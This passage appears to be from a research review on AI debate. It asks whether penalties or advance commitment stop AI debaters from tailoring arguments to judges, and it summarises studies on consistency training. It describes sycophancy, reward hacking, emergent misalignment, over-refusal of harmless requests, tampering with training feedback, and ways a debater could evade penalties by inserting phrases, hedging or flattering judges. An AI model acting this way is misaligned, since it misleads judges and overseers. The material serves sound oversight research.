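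Comparing votes under one judge also misses tailoring that doesn't help the debater win. A debater could tell L and R quite different things, and the gap would stay at zero if each judge found the two versions equally convincing. That may be acceptable if the designer only wants to prevent distorted verdicts. If the designer also wants every judge to hear the same facts, the penalty has to compare the claims as well.

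The swapping rules would also need some thought. Demir and colleagues' τ replaces words from a fixed list and can't handle names or indirect cues, which was enough for their prompts. A debate argument that opens with "as an economist, you'll know" would probably annoy a conservationist if left unchanged, which would inflate the measured gap. Rewriting it for the new reader would take another language model, which could introduce its own tailoring.

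## What happened when language models were trained to ignore who is asking?

Training a language model to ignore a cue in its prompt works fairly well when the model already behaves well without the cue, but less well when the model's reward depends on the cue, as a debater's reward depends on its judge. Researchers have tested both situations, though never with two models arguing against each other.

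### Ignoring what the user believes

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. It resembles harmful tailoring because the model changes its answer to suit the reader. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to remove sycophancy from four of Google's open Gemma models and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired ordinary multiple-choice questions with copies in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer ("I like answer A, but what do you think?").

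Researchers compared bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which teaches a model to repeat its original answer to the plain question, with activation consistency training (ACT), which teaches it to reproduce its internal activations from the plain question. They then added wrong suggestions to questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and counted how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

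| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points with either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash started out much less sycophantic and gained only 3.2 points with BCT and 0.7 with ACT. The ACT gain is within the margin of error. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by less than three points in every case.

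Training removed only part of the cue's influence on the smallest model. Before trying ACT, Irpan and colleagues overwrote the model's activations on the prompt containing the cue with those from the plain question, and the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. ACT, which trains a model to produce such activations by itself, reached 64%, or about 40% of that improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the overwriting covered the whole prompt and ACT covered only the words at the end that both versions shared.

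BCT also had an odd side effect. In Gemma 3 4B, the model's answers to the two versions became more alike while its internal activations moved further apart. A debater could likewise learn to write the same argument for an economist and a conservationist and still register internally which of them is judging. (A model can also learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it, a problem that Imran and colleagues designed rate matching to limit.)

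Irpan and colleagues ran the same comparison on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look alarming. On one test of such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. That test had only 105 requests, and the researchers say that milder settings would have made the drop smaller. Still, the model had learned to refuse requests because of their style as well as their harmful content. A debater might overgeneralize in the same way and ignore everything it knows about the judge, including what the judge needs explained.

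The researchers noticed that models trained with BCT refused more bluntly than models trained with ACT, which explained more. They suspect that training a model to match exact words makes its answers less varied. This would be a problem for a debater, because several versions of the invariance penalty can correct it only if its arguments for the same judge differ from one another.

These results show that consistency training can reduce how much a model adapts its answers to its reader when nothing rewards it for adapting. Neither method rewarded the model for agreeing with users, whereas in debate training the judge's votes would reward adapting to the judge at every step.

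### Training on the model's current answers

BCT trains the model on a fixed set of answers that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that the model tends to memorize the surface form of these answers. In their alternative, the model writes a new answer to the prompt with the cue at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the prompt without the cue, then computes how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. Training makes the model less likely to use words to which the frozen copy assigned a low probability.

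The experiments used three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with 14,222 pairs of questions for training and 6,000 different pairs for testing. Before training, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%. The more informative measure subtracts how often a model picks the same wrong answer when nobody suggests it, leaving only the suggestion's effect. On-policy training reduced that effect by 76% to 85%, depending on the model, and BCT by 36% to 72%.

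BCT also lowered the scores of one of the three models, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. With on-policy training, its scores stayed within about 7 points of where they started. This matters for debate because a debater can stop tailoring its arguments by becoming worse at arguing. Any test of an invariance penalty therefore has to measure the quality of the arguments as well as their similarity.

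For jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each protected model to adapt to its defenses. This is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, and closer to what a debater would face from an opponent that also learns. The models with on-policy training resisted about 99% of the attacks. That is better than BCT by any of the paper's figures, but the size of the gap is unclear because those figures conflict. BCT resists 87% of attacks in the abstract and about 95% in the results section, while in the introduction the attacker succeeds 87% of the time.

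An invariance penalty would have the same advantage over BCT, because the trainer calculates it on arguments the debater has just written. But on-policy training shares BCT's main drawback for a debater, because its target still comes from a frozen copy of the model. Relatedly, Han and colleagues note that the method works only if that copy already behaves well on some version of the prompt.

### When consistency preserves a fault

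If a model already misbehaves on the plain prompt, training it to be consistent may teach it to misbehave everywhere. Irpan and colleagues warn of this, and for jailbreaks they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute studied models that start out with a fault.

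Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 flawed models, each with one of four faults. Some exploited flaws in how their work was scored (reward hacking). Others were trained on bad advice about one subject and then gave harmful advice on many, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A third group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and a fourth confirmed users' wrong arithmetic. Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured how often each fault appeared before and after.

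BCT and ACT had the largest effects. ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, by 55.2 percentage points on average, and BCT reduced it by 48.5 points. Both lowered emergent misalignment by about 17 points. However, sycophancy rose by 18.8 points with ACT, and only 2 of the 20 runs reduced it. It rose by 10 points on average with BCT, but the direction varied too much between runs for this to be statistically significant. The misleading patterns in reviews showed no consistent change.

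This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani argue that Irpan's models usually answered the plain question well, so copying that answer helped. Their own models were sycophantic from the start, and the answers they copied were often sycophantic too. The starting point also mattered in another comparison, where consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Meta's Llama models but hardly changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained on human feedback.

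Africa and Mani think that consistency training weakens habits that vary a lot and strengthens stable ones. Their evidence is that when a smaller and a larger model produced training answers for the same prompts, the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The reward-hacking answers used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones followed one template of agreement and praise. This explanation is plausible, but they found that consistency itself was responsible for only part of the effect. When they trained models on their own most likely answers, without any consistency method, reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment fell slightly, and sycophancy didn't rise. So a good part of the improvement may come from retraining a model on its own text, while the methods that select or revise answers seem to have strengthened sycophancy.

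A debater that flatters every judge has the same kind of stable fault, and an invariance penalty does not discourage it. If Alice, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained, had faced several judges, it could have impersonated each of them without being penalized.

Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training. That would help less in debate, where training on the judge's votes can create new faults later. They also recommend testing models for other problems afterward. In their runs, a score for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 cases, from 0.003 to 0.113 on average.

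All the models had artificial faults, and other AI models did much of the scoring. The experiment shows that consistency training can make a fault worse, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen to a model that developed the fault naturally.

### When the reward itself favors tailoring

The experiment closest to debate is by Demir and colleagues, because it set a reward against a penalty in the same training run. The prompts came in pairs, such as one about a woman and one about a man, and neither served as the correct version for the other to copy. Similarly, if a debate trainer used an economist and a conservationist as judges, neither judge's version of an argument would be the correct one for the other to copy.

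The researchers built 2,582 counterfactual pairs from public collections of requests, 1,636 about race (Black or white) and 946 about gender. One AI model wrote the pairs, and another checked them and labeled whether the difference in race or gender should affect the answer. The main experiment used only pairs where it should not, such as a request for cooking instructions. The researchers first fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, to begin with as little bias as possible. The resulting model treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, once with the ordinary reward alone and once with each of their four objectives.

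Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less even-handed. The trained model had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions where the right answer is to treat groups equally. Three AI judges scored its open-ended responses lowest on all four criteria: whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the response avoided uninvited remarks about race or gender.

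The cause was a small bias in the reward. A response that the starting model had written for one group scored slightly higher when the prompt described that group, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The responses in this test contained none of the racial or gendered words on the researchers' swap list, so the advantage must have come from something else in them. In debate terms, this is an own-judge advantage that existed before training began, and reinforcement learning widened it. The reward model also preferred prompts about white people and men in general, but that did no harm by itself because the training method compares only responses to the same prompt.

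Each of the four objectives slowed this growth, and all of them reached about the same reward on new prompts that mentioned no group. They failed in different ways:

- **Response Matching**, which compares the model's probabilities for each next word, did well on tests with a fixed set of answers but badly on open-ended text. Responses to the two prompts began alike and then drifted apart, and the model inserted short phrases about race or gender. A few such words barely change an average over hundreds.
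- **Reward Symmetrization**, which averages a response's scores under both prompts, reduced stereotypes. But the model added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender, probably because the reward model liked them under either prompt.
- **Reward Expectation Matching**, which equalizes the average rewards, left differences in substance and in how responses discussed identity.
- **Transformed Reward Expectation Matching**, which scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, did best with the AI judges. Most of its remaining failures were unnecessary comments and disclaimers.

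A debater would probably find similar ways around each penalty. Under Response Matching, it could add "as someone who has cared for patients" to an otherwise identical argument and incur almost no penalty. If its reward were an average over judges, it might write one paragraph for the economist and another for the conservationist, unless a word limit forced it to choose.

None of the objectives kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. Even with the best one, responses written for a group scored between 0.41 and 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than responses written for the other group, a gap that had been close to zero at the start. Doubling the penalty's weight, α, from 0.1 to 0.2 made the loan-style decisions more equal but lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' scores.

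When AI judges evaluated open-ended text, each saw one response at a time and had to imagine how it would have looked for the other group. A judge can catch a stereotype this way but may miss a difference that shows only when the two responses are side by side, such as a risk that the model mentions to only one group. A test of debaters could avoid this by showing both arguments to the same reader.

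Debate training would also have a less favorable starting point. Demir and colleagues' model began with almost no group differences, whereas the models Carro and colleagues tested already changed sides to suit a judge before any debate training. A penalty would have to remove existing tailoring as well as slow its growth, and none of the four objectives has been shown to do that.

### Why a reward for balance alone leads to hedging

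A model can also become consistent by saying as little as possible. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly, in work from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley. It studies covert political bias, where a model treats comparable subjects on the left and right differently without stating an opinion. For example, a model may criticize one religion at length but respond with caveats to the same request about another. The prompts it compares differ in subject, not in who is reading, so the experiment is further from debate than Demir's.

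Qwen3-14B was trained on about 1,000 prompts. Half were open questions, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", and the model was rewarded for balance. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. An AI judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale between the two, and answers in the middle earned the highest reward. The other half were requests to explain how good or bad something on the left or right was, and the model was rewarded for doing so fully.

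Phan and colleagues report that training a model for balance alone pushes it toward uniform hedging. An answer that presents both sides, adds caveats to everything and commits to nothing has no slant for the judge to find, so it earns the top score. They found the same tradeoff between balance and helpfulness when they used instructions instead of training. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt that its developer, Anthropic, had written to make it even-handed, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

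To counter the shortcut, they had the judge of the balance prompts also rate helpfulness, and multiplied the two ratings. For balance, an answer in the middle of the political scale earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. For helpfulness, a helpful answer earns 3 points, a noncommittal one 1 and an unusable one 0. The last column shows what would have happened if they had added the ratings.

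| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and balanced | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Helpful, slight slant | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Helpful, strong slant | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but unusable | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the helpfulness and balance scores were added, a hedging answer would tie with a helpful answer that leans slightly to one side, and an unusable answer would still get 4 points for having no slant. When the scores are multiplied, balance adds nothing unless the answer also helps. A hedging answer still beats a helpful but strongly slanted one, 4 to 3, so helpfulness doesn't always outweigh slant.

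After training, the model's balance score (which Phan and colleagues call Sentiment Consistency) rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The scores came from 1,000 pairs of requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the main comparison, the best of which scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The model also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of political even-handedness written by other researchers.

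The judge for these scores was GPT-5.5, not the model that supplied the training reward. When Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges, the trained model's balance ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%. It still scored higher than every other model compared, but a score that shifts this much with the judge is a rough measure. The definition of balance also depends on the two slanted answers. When the researchers tried using GPT-5.5 to write these answers, fewer than half of the pairs differed enough to be useful.

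The usual invariance penalty is subtracted from a debater's win rate and grows as its arguments differ more between judges. A debater that gives every judge the same bland argument therefore avoids the penalty and keeps whatever votes it gets. A trainer could instead multiply the vote share by a similarity score between 0 and 1, so that a debater that wins no votes gets no reward for consistency. Nobody seems to have tried this with debaters.

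### What an opponent, a reward for winning and several rounds would change

A reward for winning rules out vague, hedged arguments only if a specific argument works with most judges. Suppose both debaters hedge and each wins half the time, until one finds an argument that beats hedging 70% of the time with judge L but only 20% with judge R, and another that does the reverse. Without a penalty, it would use each argument with the right judge and win 70% of the time. With a penalty of λ per bit of divergence between its arguments to the two judges, hedging becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 0.42, because either argument used on both judges wins only 45% of the time. Both debaters then stay vague, and the judge learns little from either.

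In debate training, the trainer might not notice that a penalty is too strong. Demir and colleagues could tell that their strongest penalty was too strong partly because the model's reward fell. In a debate, the two sides' vote shares always add up to one, so the average reward before the penalty is one half whether the arguments are excellent or empty. The trainer would need an outside measure, such as how often the judge is right on questions with known answers.

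Debaters also have a stronger incentive to tailor their arguments than the models in any of these experiments, because the judge described in the prompt is the one who votes. Irpan's and Han's models got no reward for following the cue during training, and Demir's got only a small accidental bonus of 0.09 to 0.15 points. If that bonus was enough to produce clear differences between groups, a reward that depends openly on the judge should produce larger ones, and a penalty weight that worked for Demir and colleagues may be too low for debaters.

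A judge's profile can also influence a debater indirectly, through its opponent. Suppose the opponent still tailors its arguments a little, opening with costs when the judge is an economist and with emissions when the judge is a conservationist. A debater that ignores the profile will still discuss costs with the economist, because it has to answer the opponent. Comparing the debater's replies for the two judges on the same transcript avoids penalizing it for this. But the economist and the conservationist will still hear different debates unless the trainer penalizes the opponent too.

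This leftover tailoring can build up over several rounds, because each argument becomes part of the prompt for the next. The models in these experiments had the cue from the start and wrote only one response. Phan and colleagues note that their method may miss bias that appears only over a long conversation, for example after a user has revealed a political opinion. A judge who asks questions between rounds would reveal opinions in the same way, so a debater could pass a test on its opening argument, when it knows little about the judge, and still be tailoring by the third round.

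## Does committing to arguments before the judge is known achieve the same thing?

Debaters who must commit to their arguments before anyone picks the judge cannot tailor them to that judge. The rule therefore does what an invariance penalty aims to do, without needing a penalty weight. However, a debater can still write for the most common kind of judge, and the judge has less room to ask questions. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters this way, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, economic theory about persuasion, and debate experiments that locked part of the debate for other reasons.

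### The protocol

1. The organizer fixes the judge pool, the set of people or AI models from which the judge will come.
2. Each debater submits its arguments.
3. The organizer locks the submissions so that nobody can change them.
4. The organizer draws a judge from the pool at random.
5. The judge reads the locked arguments and votes.

In training, one organization usually runs both debaters and the judge, so it can lock in the arguments without special equipment. The trainer leaves the judge profile out of the prompt and draws the judge after the debaters have finished writing. Some experiments already come close to this. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' instructions mention a judge who will decide the winner after three rounds, but don't describe the judge.

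A stronger way to lock in arguments matters when the debaters belong to different companies, or when an outsider wants to check that nobody edited an argument after the judge was drawn. Each side can publish a cryptographic hash of its argument, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing a single comma changes the hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. After the organizer draws the judge, each side reveals its text so that anyone can recompute the hash. A short argument needs some random characters added before hashing, or an opponent could guess likely texts and test them. A timestamp from a trusted third party is simpler, but it is only as reliable as the third party.

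Committing to arguments early doesn't help if a debater can submit ten arguments and later reveal the one that suits the judge, so each debater should get one submission. A debater that refuses to reveal its argument after seeing the judge should lose. The judge also has to be chosen at random, because if the organizer tends to send medical questions to doctors, a debater can guess its judge from the question.

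A debater that must use the same argument for every judge does best by choosing the one with the highest average win rate across the pool. In the earlier example with two equally likely judges, L and R, this is the neutral argument, which wins with probability 0.60, compared with 0.55 for an argument that suits only one judge. The invariance penalty gets this result only if λ is large enough, and no λ is large enough when the neutral argument is weak. Commitment prevents tailoring whether or not the neutral argument is weak, because the debater has no information about its judge.

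### How much of the debate to lock

Locking the whole transcript before the organizer draws the judge gives the most protection, and the debaters can still rebut each other. The three-round format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* would need almost no change, because the judge decides only at the end.

If debaters commit to their arguments before the judge is known, the judge can't question them or extend the debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge interacts with the debaters between turns. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), an AI judge can extend the debate, explain what information it still needs and put specific questions to particular debaters. With a locked transcript, a judge who misunderstands a term in the first round can't ask what it means. The organizer could have a stand-in from the pool of possible judges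 ask questions before the real judge is drawn, but the stand-in may not share the real judge's confusion.

If debaters commit only to their opening arguments, the judge can still ask questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses a format that would suit this. Two debaters with equal access to the evidence accuse different suspects in a detective story. They first present selected facts without interpreting them, then argue for their suspect's guilt, and then write rebuttals. An organizer could lock the facts and arguments before drawing the judge, and leave the rebuttals open.

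Debaters would then tailor their rebuttals instead. Suppose a debater's locked opening on the nuclear plant gives equal space to cost and emissions. Once it learns that the judge is an economist, it can spend its whole rebuttal on cost. The judge reads the rebuttal last, so this may matter more than the balance of the opening.

A third option is to lock the claims and evidence before the judge is drawn and let the debaters choose the wording afterward. They could then define a term for a lay judge and leave the definition out for a doctor. They could also stress whichever claims the judge likes, unless the rules fix how much space each claim gets.

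In OpenAI's digit game, the honest debater won more often when the liar had to name a false digit in advance. The honest debater's win rate rose from 74.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 59.7% to 85.2% with four. However, the judge was always the same image classifier, and the debaters could consult it thousands of times while planning a move. The rule kept the liar from adapting its claim to the pixels already revealed, which is different from adapting to a judge.

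Claims in ordinary language are harder to lock. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles that people held at OpenAI in 2019. Even when the researchers tried to make dishonest debaters commit to a claim, the debaters often kept it ambiguous enough to reinterpret later. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" meant the ice and the air in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. Even with a locked list of claims, a debater could use similar ambiguity to give an economist one reading and a conservationist another.

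Their solution was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The question and answer were each limited to 200 characters. The copy had no access to the later debate, so it couldn't choose the most convenient meaning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar version, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a proposition is true or false.

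The same technique could let the judge ask questions again. After the draw, the organizer would put each question to a copy of the debater from before the draw, so the copy would know nothing about the judge except what the question reveals. "What will this do to my electricity bill?" reveals a lot, so the organizer might have to reword questions neutrally or ask for a yes or no. The rules that Barnes and colleagues used let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge the answer it preferred. If a debater did this after the draw, it could pick the answer that suited the judge, so the organizer should keep only the first answer.

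### Describing one judge and scoring with another

A trainer can also keep a judge profile in the prompt but have a judge drawn independently from the pool score the argument. The profile then gives the debater no information about who will vote. In the two-judge example, each argument earns the same expected reward as under commitment, or under Demir and colleagues' Reward Symmetrization, which averages an argument's scores under both prompts. Drawing one judge takes half as many votes but makes the reward noisier, because L's favorite argument earns 0.70 or 0.40 depending on the draw.

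This variant trains the debater to ignore a profile, while commitment only withholds it. A debater that never saw a profile in training may pander to users if it is later deployed with a prompt that describes them. Carro and colleagues tried a similar arrangement without any training. They described a hostile persona to their debaters but had an objective model do the judging, and the debaters still changed sides to suit the persona. Training with another judge's scores therefore has to continue long enough to overcome a habit that models already have. A debater might also learn only that the descriptions in its training prompts are unreliable, and still rely on descriptions elsewhere.

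The scoring judge doesn't have to be fully independent of the described judge. If the two are the same type a fraction s of the time, tailored arguments win 0.40 + 0.30s of the time. The neutral argument, which wins 0.60 of the time, wins more often than tailored ones until s exceeds two thirds. If the neutral argument won only 0.55 of the time, tailored ones would win more often once s exceeded one half.

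*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar separation to a different problem, in which AI agents interfere with the feedback that trains them. Normally a supervisor rates the action an agent takes, so an action that corrupts the rating can receive a high score. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and the supervisor rates another, sampled separately, so corrupting the rating no longer favors the action that caused the corruption.

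The comparison with debate is limited because a judge has to read an argument to rate it, so nobody can separate the argument from its effect on the judge. An independent scoring judge removes the reward for exploiting one judge's known preferences, but arguments such as Alice's impersonations of the judge, which exploit a weakness common to the whole pool of judges, still earn a reward.

The decoupled approval experiments also included an approach closer to an invariance penalty. The researchers kept an ordinary reward and subtracted a penalty when a neural network detected tampering. Training that network required labeled examples of tampering. An invariance penalty doesn't need labels, because a counterfactual pair shows directly how the argument changed. But someone still has to decide which changes to penalize, and a trainer who uses an independent scoring judge can skip that decision.

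### One message for a whole population

A debater that doesn't know its judge is in the same position as a politician addressing a crowd. In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2023) notes that a single listener of unknown type can represent a population of listeners who all hear the same message. An argument's chance of winning over a judge drawn at random from a pool equals the share of the pool it would win over on average.

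Economists have modeled when a speaker gains by addressing people separately. In these models, a sender knows something about the world and decides what to reveal, while the receivers know how the sender decides and draw rational conclusions. Public persuasion gives everyone the same information, while private persuasion lets the sender give each receiver something different. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) shows that the best private scheme can outperform the best public one by a large factor, because a public channel limits how differently the sender can treat receivers. These models have no opponent and no lying, so they are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect in debate than its size.

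Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) show in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, under certain conditions, a sender gains nothing by asking about the receiver's type and tailoring information to his answer. The sender can achieve the same result by giving everyone the same information.

For example, suppose a fundraiser knows the quality of a project, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A donor gives only if the expected quality reaches his personal bar, which is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A fundraiser who knows that the bar is 0.8 reveals only whether the quality exceeds 0.6. Projects above 0.6 have an average quality of 0.8, which is just enough, so the donor gives 40% of the time. He would give only 20% of the time if he knew the exact quality. Averaged over all bars, a fundraiser who knows each donor's bar gets a donation 75%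 of the time.

Now suppose the fundraiser has to ask the donor for his bar. A donor whose bar is 0.8 does better by claiming it is 0.9, because the fundraiser will then reveal whether the quality exceeds 0.8, which is what he wants to know. Once the fundraiser accounts for such answers, it succeeds 50% of the time, the same as with a single public message and 25 percentage points less than when it knows the donor's bar.

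The theorem depends on several conditions that Kolotilin and colleagues set out. The receiver chooses between two actions, such as giving or not giving. His payoff rises in a straight line with the fact in question, so that only its expected value matters to him. His type is also independent of that fact. In their supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that with three or more actions, or with payoffs that don't follow a straight line, a sender can gain by tailoring to what the receiver reports. (With only two possible states of the world, the payoffs always fit a straight line and the result holds again.)

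The theorem requires the judge to have two actions, which is true when the judge picks one of two debaters but not when the judge assigns a probability to each answer, as in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. The independence condition could fail if judges with a certain background tend to get questions with a certain kind of answer.

For debate, the result suggests that it matters how a debater learns about its judge. A debater with a written profile of the judge is like the fundraiser who knows the bar. A judge's questions are like the donor's answers, and in theory she can choose them carefully enough to reveal nothing useful, but real judges probably don't. A judge who asks about her electricity bill usually cares about it, so a debater that learns her type from her questions is closer to the fundraiser who knows the bar.

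### Tailoring to the majority

When the two types of judge are equally common, the best single argument in the example is the neutral one. In a pool with more judges of type L, L's favorite argument wins more often on average:

| Share of type L in the pool | L's favorite argument | R's favorite argument | Neutral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 67% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
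| 80% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A debater that commits to its arguments before the judge is known can't tailor them to the individual judge, but it can still tailor them to the majority. Once more than two thirds of the pool is type L, a committed debater writes for L. In a pool that is 80% L, the L judges hear exactly what they would have heard from a debater that knew their type. The other 20% hear an argument written for L, which wins with them only 40% of the time.

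An invariance penalty has the same limitation. If the win rates in its objective reflect the same 80% pool, a very high λ also leads the debater to write L's favorite argument for every judge. The divergence is then zero, so the penalty is zero too.

Larger panels don't help either. OpenAI suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge at countering people's tendency to stick with their existing beliefs. But if the organizer draws three judges from the 80% pool and they vote independently, L's favorite argument wins 70.5% of debates and the neutral argument wins 64.8%, so the lead grows from 4 points to almost 6.

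*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example of how a sender can win over a majority with true statements. A candidate holds one of three positions, A, B or C, with equal probability, and each of three voters likes a different position. A voter gets +1 from the candidate if she likes his position and −1 if she doesn't. She gets −1/4 from his rival whatever the candidate's position. With no information, every voter expects −1/3 from the candidate and prefers the rival. If the candidate's position becomes public, he wins one vote.

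But a politician who knows the position can announce one of the two the candidate does not hold, chosen at random. After hearing "not A", the voters who like B and C each think they have a one-half chance of getting their wish. They expect 0 from the candidate, which beats −1/4, so the candidate wins every election by two votes to one. The politician gives everyone the same true message, without speaking to any voter privately. A debater before a panel of three could do the same by selecting facts carefully, provided that its opponent didn't supply the missing ones. If the opponent could state the candidate's position, the candidate would get only one vote.

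Keeping the make-up of the pool secret would not stop a debater trained on the pool's verdicts from gradually learning which arguments suit most of its judges, because reinforcement learning rewards average results. Secrecy would work better on a debater that prepares for the worst case. Sapiro-Gheiler studies a sender who does this, knowing the average receiver's bar but not how the bars are distributed. Such a sender does not aim at one group's bar. In the example with two judges, an equally cautious debater would write the neutral argument, which wins 0.60 of the time in any pool, because L's favorite could win only 0.40 of the time.

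Balancing the pool or the scoring is a more reliable remedy. In the 80% pool, a trainer could count each verdict from a type R judge four times as heavily as one from a type L judge. L's favorite argument would then score 0.55 and the neutral argument 0.60, as in a balanced pool. But the trainer has to know which types to balance. A pool with equal numbers of economists and conservationists may still consist mostly of city dwellers, and a debater could tailor its arguments to them.

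### Whether a mixed audience keeps debaters honest

A speaker who tells two groups contradictory things in private may have to choose one story when both are listening. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes this situation with a speaker who knows which of two states is true and makes claims that nobody can verify. In one example, a politician wants votes from both liberal and conservative constituents, so neither group can believe him in private, but a claim he makes in front of both may be credible.

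In their model, v is how much more the sender gains with the first audience by telling the truth than by lying, assuming the audience believes the sender either way, and w is the same difference for the second audience. Both are defined for each state, and a negative value means the sender is tempted to lie. In private, the sender can be credible with the first audience if v is positive in both states, and with the second if w is. In public, the sender can be credible with both audiences if v + w is positive in both states.

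Suppose that appearing liberal rather than conservative gains a politician 2 with liberals and loses him 2 with conservatives, and that lying loses him 1 with either group. A liberal politician gains 2 + 1 = 3 by telling liberals the truth instead of lying, but −2 + 1 = −1 by telling conservatives the truth. For a conservative politician, the numbers are reversed. If he speaks to each group in private, he always has a reason to lie to one of them. If he speaks to both in public, he gains 3 − 1 = 2 from honesty whichever type he is, because the two groups' preferences cancel out and only the penalty for lying remains. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

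If lying had no downside, a politician who cares only about votes would have no reason to prefer the truth, and neither would a debater rewarded only for verdicts. Commitment can make contradictory promises useless, but something else has to discourage false claims, and in a debate that is mainly the opponent's rebuttal. Commitment also doesn't discourage a false claim that both kinds of judge would like to believe.

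Mutual discipline also depends on the mix of judges in the pool. A committed debater faces one judge drawn at random, so the gain from each type of judge is weighted by how common that type is. With the politician's numbers, telling the truth is the better choice as long as neither type makes up more than 75% of the pool. If 80% are liberals, a conservative who tells the truth has an expected gain of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so he does better by claiming to be a liberal.

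A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the subject will read them. Similarly, a debater might admit a minor weakness to an expert judge, who would know how little it matters, but omit it if the judge might instead be a layperson.

These results assume that nobody can check what the sender claims, but debaters can often quote evidence that the judge can trust, as they do in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Lobbying with two audiences*, a later comparison of public and private communication, finds that mutual discipline disappears when a sender can certify its statements. The sender can then end up revealing everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. If that carries over to debates with verified quotations,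 a committed debater might show its judge less of the evidence than one that knew who was judging.

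## Does the penalty also suppress useful changes in explanation?

A penalty on every difference in wording would suppress useful changes in explanation along with harmful tailoring. Penalizing only differences in claims would leave more room for explanation, but someone would have to decide which changes count as explanation, and people will disagree about that.

A lay judge can't weigh an argument that depends on a word she doesn't know, while an expert gains nothing from having the word explained. If the debater has to write one text for both, at least one of them gets a worse explanation and may reach worse verdicts. Making debaters commit to their arguments before the judge is chosen has the same drawback.

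### Five changes to one argument

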